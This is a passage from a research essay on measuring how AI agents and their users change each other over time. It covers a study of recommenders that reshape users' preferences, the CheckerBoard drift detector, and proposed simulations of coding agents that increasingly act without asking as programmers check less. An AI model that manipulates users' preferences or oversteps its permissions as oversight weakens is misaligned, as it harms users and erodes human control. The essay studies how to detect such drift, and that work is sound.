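The same approach could estimate how carefully a programmer reads proposed changes. Suppose careful readers approve 20 per cent of bad changes and careless ones approve 90 per cent. If the model starts by giving the two types equal probability, it predicts a 55 per cent chance that she will approve the next bad change. If she does, the probability that she is careless rises to 0.45/0.55, or 82 per cent. This only works if the researcher knows which changes were bad, because approving a good change is weak evidence of whether someone read it.

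To predict the effect of a new recommender, the program lets the recommender choose what to show next, samples the user's choice from the predicted probabilities, adds that choice to the history and repeats. Many such runs give a forecast of how users' preferences would change.

The researcher must then decide which changes in preferences are a problem. Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts", changes that they have some reason to trust, and flag a recommender whose effects differ greatly from them. One baseline is the preferences people started with. Another is how those preferences would have changed with random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. They evaluate the items people chose using both these baseline preferences and the preferences people ended up with.

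The table compares two recommenders trained to maximise long-term reward. The second also earned reward for choices that users would have valued under the two safe baselines.

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Trained for engagement only | Trained with safe shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their starting preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

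The first recommender pleased people by changing them into people it could please. By their original standards, what they chose was worth nothing.

These users were simulated, because checking the method requires knowing people's true preferences. They followed a rule from an economic theory in which people adopt preferences that are convenient to hold, and Carroll and colleagues set up the experiment so that manipulating users would benefit the recommender. The network learned from 7,500 histories of ten choices each and predicted preferences almost as well as a method that was given the true rule. But when the researchers used the network to train an engagement-only recommender, it estimated the recommender's total score on the three measures at 7.17, and the true total was 3.36. For the recommender trained with safe shifts, the estimate was 15.15, close to the true total of 15.52. The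 network ranked the two recommenders correctly, but a developer who relied on it would have underestimated how bad the first one was.

Records of real users also need to cover a variety of agents. If every programmer in the data has used an assistant that asks about ten questions a day, the records can't show how they would respond to thirty. Randomly varying the number of questions during ordinary use would help provide this variety and avoid the confusion between cause and effect that distorted the analysis of Pandora's usage records.

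### Detecting whether a model causes its own drift

A developer may notice that users' requests to a deployed agent are changing and want to know whether the agent is the cause. Ordinary drift detectors flag changes in the incoming data or the model's error rate, whatever the cause. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes CheckerBoard, a method that looks for drift caused by the model's own predictions.

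Suppose a bank suspects that approving certain loan applications attracts more applications like them. CheckerBoard temporarily replaces the bank's model with an arbitrary pattern. For the first 1,000 applications, it might approve everyone with an income below some level and reject everyone above it, then do the opposite for the next 1,000, and so on. It compares the first and last 100 applications in each period. If approvals attract similar applicants, each income group should grow while the bank is approving it and stop growing after the switch. A recession would also change who applies, but those changes wouldn't reverse each time the bank switched.

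In simulated data, the method detected strong effects more than 90 per cent of the time, and it usually raised no alarm when sudden or gradual changes had other causes. It missed most weak effects. In one set of runs, it raised an alarm in 4 per cent of cases with the weakest effect and 10 per cent of cases with no effect. False alarms reached 20 per cent in some experiments, although the statistical threshold was set at 1 per cent, so a single alarm is not very strong evidence.

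A developer could alternate between periods when an agent asks many questions and periods when it asks few, with half the users on the opposite schedule. Each period would have to be long enough for users' habits to change. If users each week close 10 per cent of the remaining gap between their current habits and the ones they would eventually settle into, switching every fortnight would reverse the change before it was a fifth complete.

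Gower-Winter and colleagues also find that detection becomes much harder once a model and its users have settled into a stable pattern, because nothing is drifting. The developer of an established product might therefore see no drift either because people never adapted or because they finished adapting a year ago. The developer can distinguish the two by changing the agent's behaviour on purpose, but this means giving some people a worse agent. CheckerBoard likewise requires deliberately wrong predictions, and its creators have tried it only on simulated effects, some of them added to real data sets. It failed on credit card fraud data, where only 0.17 per cent of cases were fraudulent. Serious mistakes by agents are rare too, so it would be better to track a common behaviour, such as how long people take to approve a change.

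### A laboratory experiment with three kinds of user

None of these methods directly measures how much of an agent's drift comes from its users' reactions. A simulation could measure this by giving the same agent to static, scripted and responsive users. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

A researcher runs many copies of a coding agent for 26 simulated weeks. Every copy gets the same projects and deadlines, and only the simulated programmers differ. Static programmers stay equally careful throughout, scripted programmers become less careful in a pattern recorded from another run, and responsive programmers react to how their own agent behaves.

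At the end, the researcher freezes the agents and gives each one the same 100 test tasks, much as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did with their email agent. An agent's drift score is the number of tasks in which it takes an action it would have asked about at the start.

Suppose the average scores are 10 with static programmers, 14 with scripted ones and 20 with responsive ones. The 4-point gap between static and scripted is the effect of users changing at all, and the 6-point gap between scripted and responsive is the effect of feedback. If the users' reaction is complete by week 26, then g, the strength of that reaction in the first section's model, is 6/20, or 0.3.

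The recording should come from responsive programmers who work with a frozen copy of the agent, whose memory and weights never change. These programmers get used to the agent but have no drift to react to.

Recording users with a learning agent instead would ruin the experiment, although it seems the more natural choice, because their recorded habits would already include their reaction to the agent's drift. Another copy of the agent given the same habits would drift by about the same amount, so the scripted score would also be about 20. The second gap would almost vanish, and the researcher would conclude that feedback didn't matter even though g was still 0.3.

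The number of runs needed depends on how strong the feedback is. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10, then 50 runs of each kind give the second gap a standard error of 2, so a gap of 6 would be easy to detect. If g were 0.1, the gap would be only 1.6, and detecting it equally well would take about 740 runs of each kind. Giving matching runs the same projects and random choices could reduce the number of runs needed in both cases.

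### Changing the strength and speed of the response

The results depend on a guess about how real programmers react to the agent, and that guess may be wrong. The researcher should therefore repeat the experiment, varying how strongly and how quickly the simulated programmers adapt, and check whether the practical conclusion changes.

Suppose the agent above is assistant A, and the developer is choosing between it and assistant B, which drifts by 18 with all three kinds of user. With static users, A looks much better, at 10 compared with 18. To see how A would do with other kinds of responsive user, let R be the extra drift due to their reaction, starting at zero. Each week,

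R becomes (1 − c)R + c × g × (14 + R)

where 14 is A's drift with scripted users and c is the share of the remaining adjustment that people make in a week. This treats the 14 as present from the beginning, which simplifies the arithmetic. A full experiment would rerun the simulation for each combination.

Studies suggest that people adapt at a wide range of speeds. At 5 per cent a week, they take a little over a year to adapt almost completely, roughly as Pandora's listeners did. At 15 per cent, they get halfway in about a month, like social media users after a ranking change. Hired testers began refusing fewer dangerous commands within a single session. No comparable studies have measured g for agents, so the range of strengths has to be wide and should include a negative value for users who become more careful as the agent oversteps. The table shows A's drift after 26 weeks.

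| Strength of reaction (g) | 5% a week | 15% a week | Complete within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 11.3 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 0.1 | 15.1 | 15.5 | 15.6 |
| 0.3 | 17.6 | 19.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 20.8 | 26.2 | 28.0 |

A drifts less than B in seven of the twelve cases. The choice between them depends mainly on strength, because A's eventual drift exceeds 18 whenever g is above 0.22. Speed decides the result only when g is 0.3. With slow users, A still drifts slightly less than B at week 26 but overtakes it around week 31, so a six-month simulation would end about five weeks before the ranking reversed.

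The developer now needs a study of real people only to find out whether g is above or below about 0.22. If B had drifted by 40, A would have won in every case, and she could have skipped the study.

### Objections to responsive simulators

A responsive simulator may reveal only what its author assumed, as happened with the recommender models of boredom and growing interest.

The objection applies to only half of the loop. In simple cases, g is the product of two numbers:

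g = a × b

Here b is how much users' habits change when the agent drifts, and a is how much the agent drifts when users' habits change. The author has to assume b but can measure a in a simulation, because a depends on how a real agent's memory and training respond to different users. This doesn't require responsive users. The researcher can run static programmers with several fixed levels of attention and compare how far their agents drift.

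The second objection is that long simulations become unrealistic, with users who repeat themselves and seldom have bad days. Running three kinds of user helps because they share many of these faults, but comparing their scores doesn't always remove the faults' effects. If repetitive conversations added 5 points of drift to every agent, the static and scripted scores would be 15 and 19, still 4 apart. But the responsive programmers would also react to the extra drift, raising their score to about 27 and widening the gap between the scripted and responsive scores from 6 to 8.

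Language models also have trouble with the passage of time. Mitchell and colleagues note that a model can fail to distinguish ten worrying remarks in one conversation from ten spread over ten weeks. A model playing a programmer may therefore become as impatient in an afternoon as a person would over several months. A safer design stores attention, patience and elapsed time as numbers in an ordinary program, which updates them between sessions and uses the language model only to write what the simulated programmer says.

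Following real people avoids these problems but creates others. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists recruitment, dropout, software bugs and updates among the difficulties. Researchers also have to decide how often to contact participants, because frequent questions give better data but burden people and make their use less natural. A question such as "How carefully did you check the agent's work this week?" could make someone more careful.

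Developers replace models so quickly that a six-month panel study may outlast the agent it studies. It therefore makes sense to study how people respond to general features, such as how often an agent asks for permission, rather than the overall effect of one product. Findings about these features are more likely to apply to the next agent, though people might respond differently to an agent that is right much more often.

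Researchers can't ethically let an agent damage someone's real project to see whether that person notices, or deliberately make people dependent on it. They can plant harmless errors in a practice project, provided they get consent to some deception in advance and explain it afterwards. They will still have to use simulations for the most dangerous cases, where they will have the least human evidence to check the results against.

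### What small studies of people could supply

A small study could settle whether people stop reading permission requests. Anthropic's experiment with hired testers left this open because the company did not say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random time. Researchers could randomly assign people to see a harmless imitation of such a command either early or late. By the usual statistical standards, about 100 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall as large as the one Anthropic reported. Testing the same people again the next morning would show whether their attention had recovered, which largely determines whether the effect can build up over months.

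Estimating b takes a longer study with agents that behave differently. Suppose simulations show that an agent's drift rises by 3 percentage points when its user reads 10 percentage points fewer of its changes, so a is 0.3. Researchers then give each person one of two agents, one of which acts without asking in 10 more tasks out of 100 than the other. If people with that agent read 5 percentage points fewer of its changes, b is 0.5 and g is 0.15. A's eventual drift would be 14/0.85, or 16.5, and A would remain the better choice. If the true difference in reading could be anywhere from 2 to 8 points, g would lie between 0.06 and 0.24, so the result would favour A without quite ruling out B.

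Such a study could also test whether feedback amplifies or damps drift. The researchers could have the agent overstep harmlessly at random times and observe whether people check more or less over the next few days. They should record who stops using the agent as well.

A twelve-week experiment, about as long as the longest controlled trials so far, would be long enough to observe many habits changing. People who make 15 per cent of their remaining change each week complete 86 per cent of the total in that time, and people who make 5 per cent complete 46 per cent. Researchers could fit the simulator to the first four weeks and publish its predictions for the next eight before looking at the results from those weeks. If the simulator can't predict week twelve for the people it was fitted to, there is little reason to trust its forecasts for week fifty.
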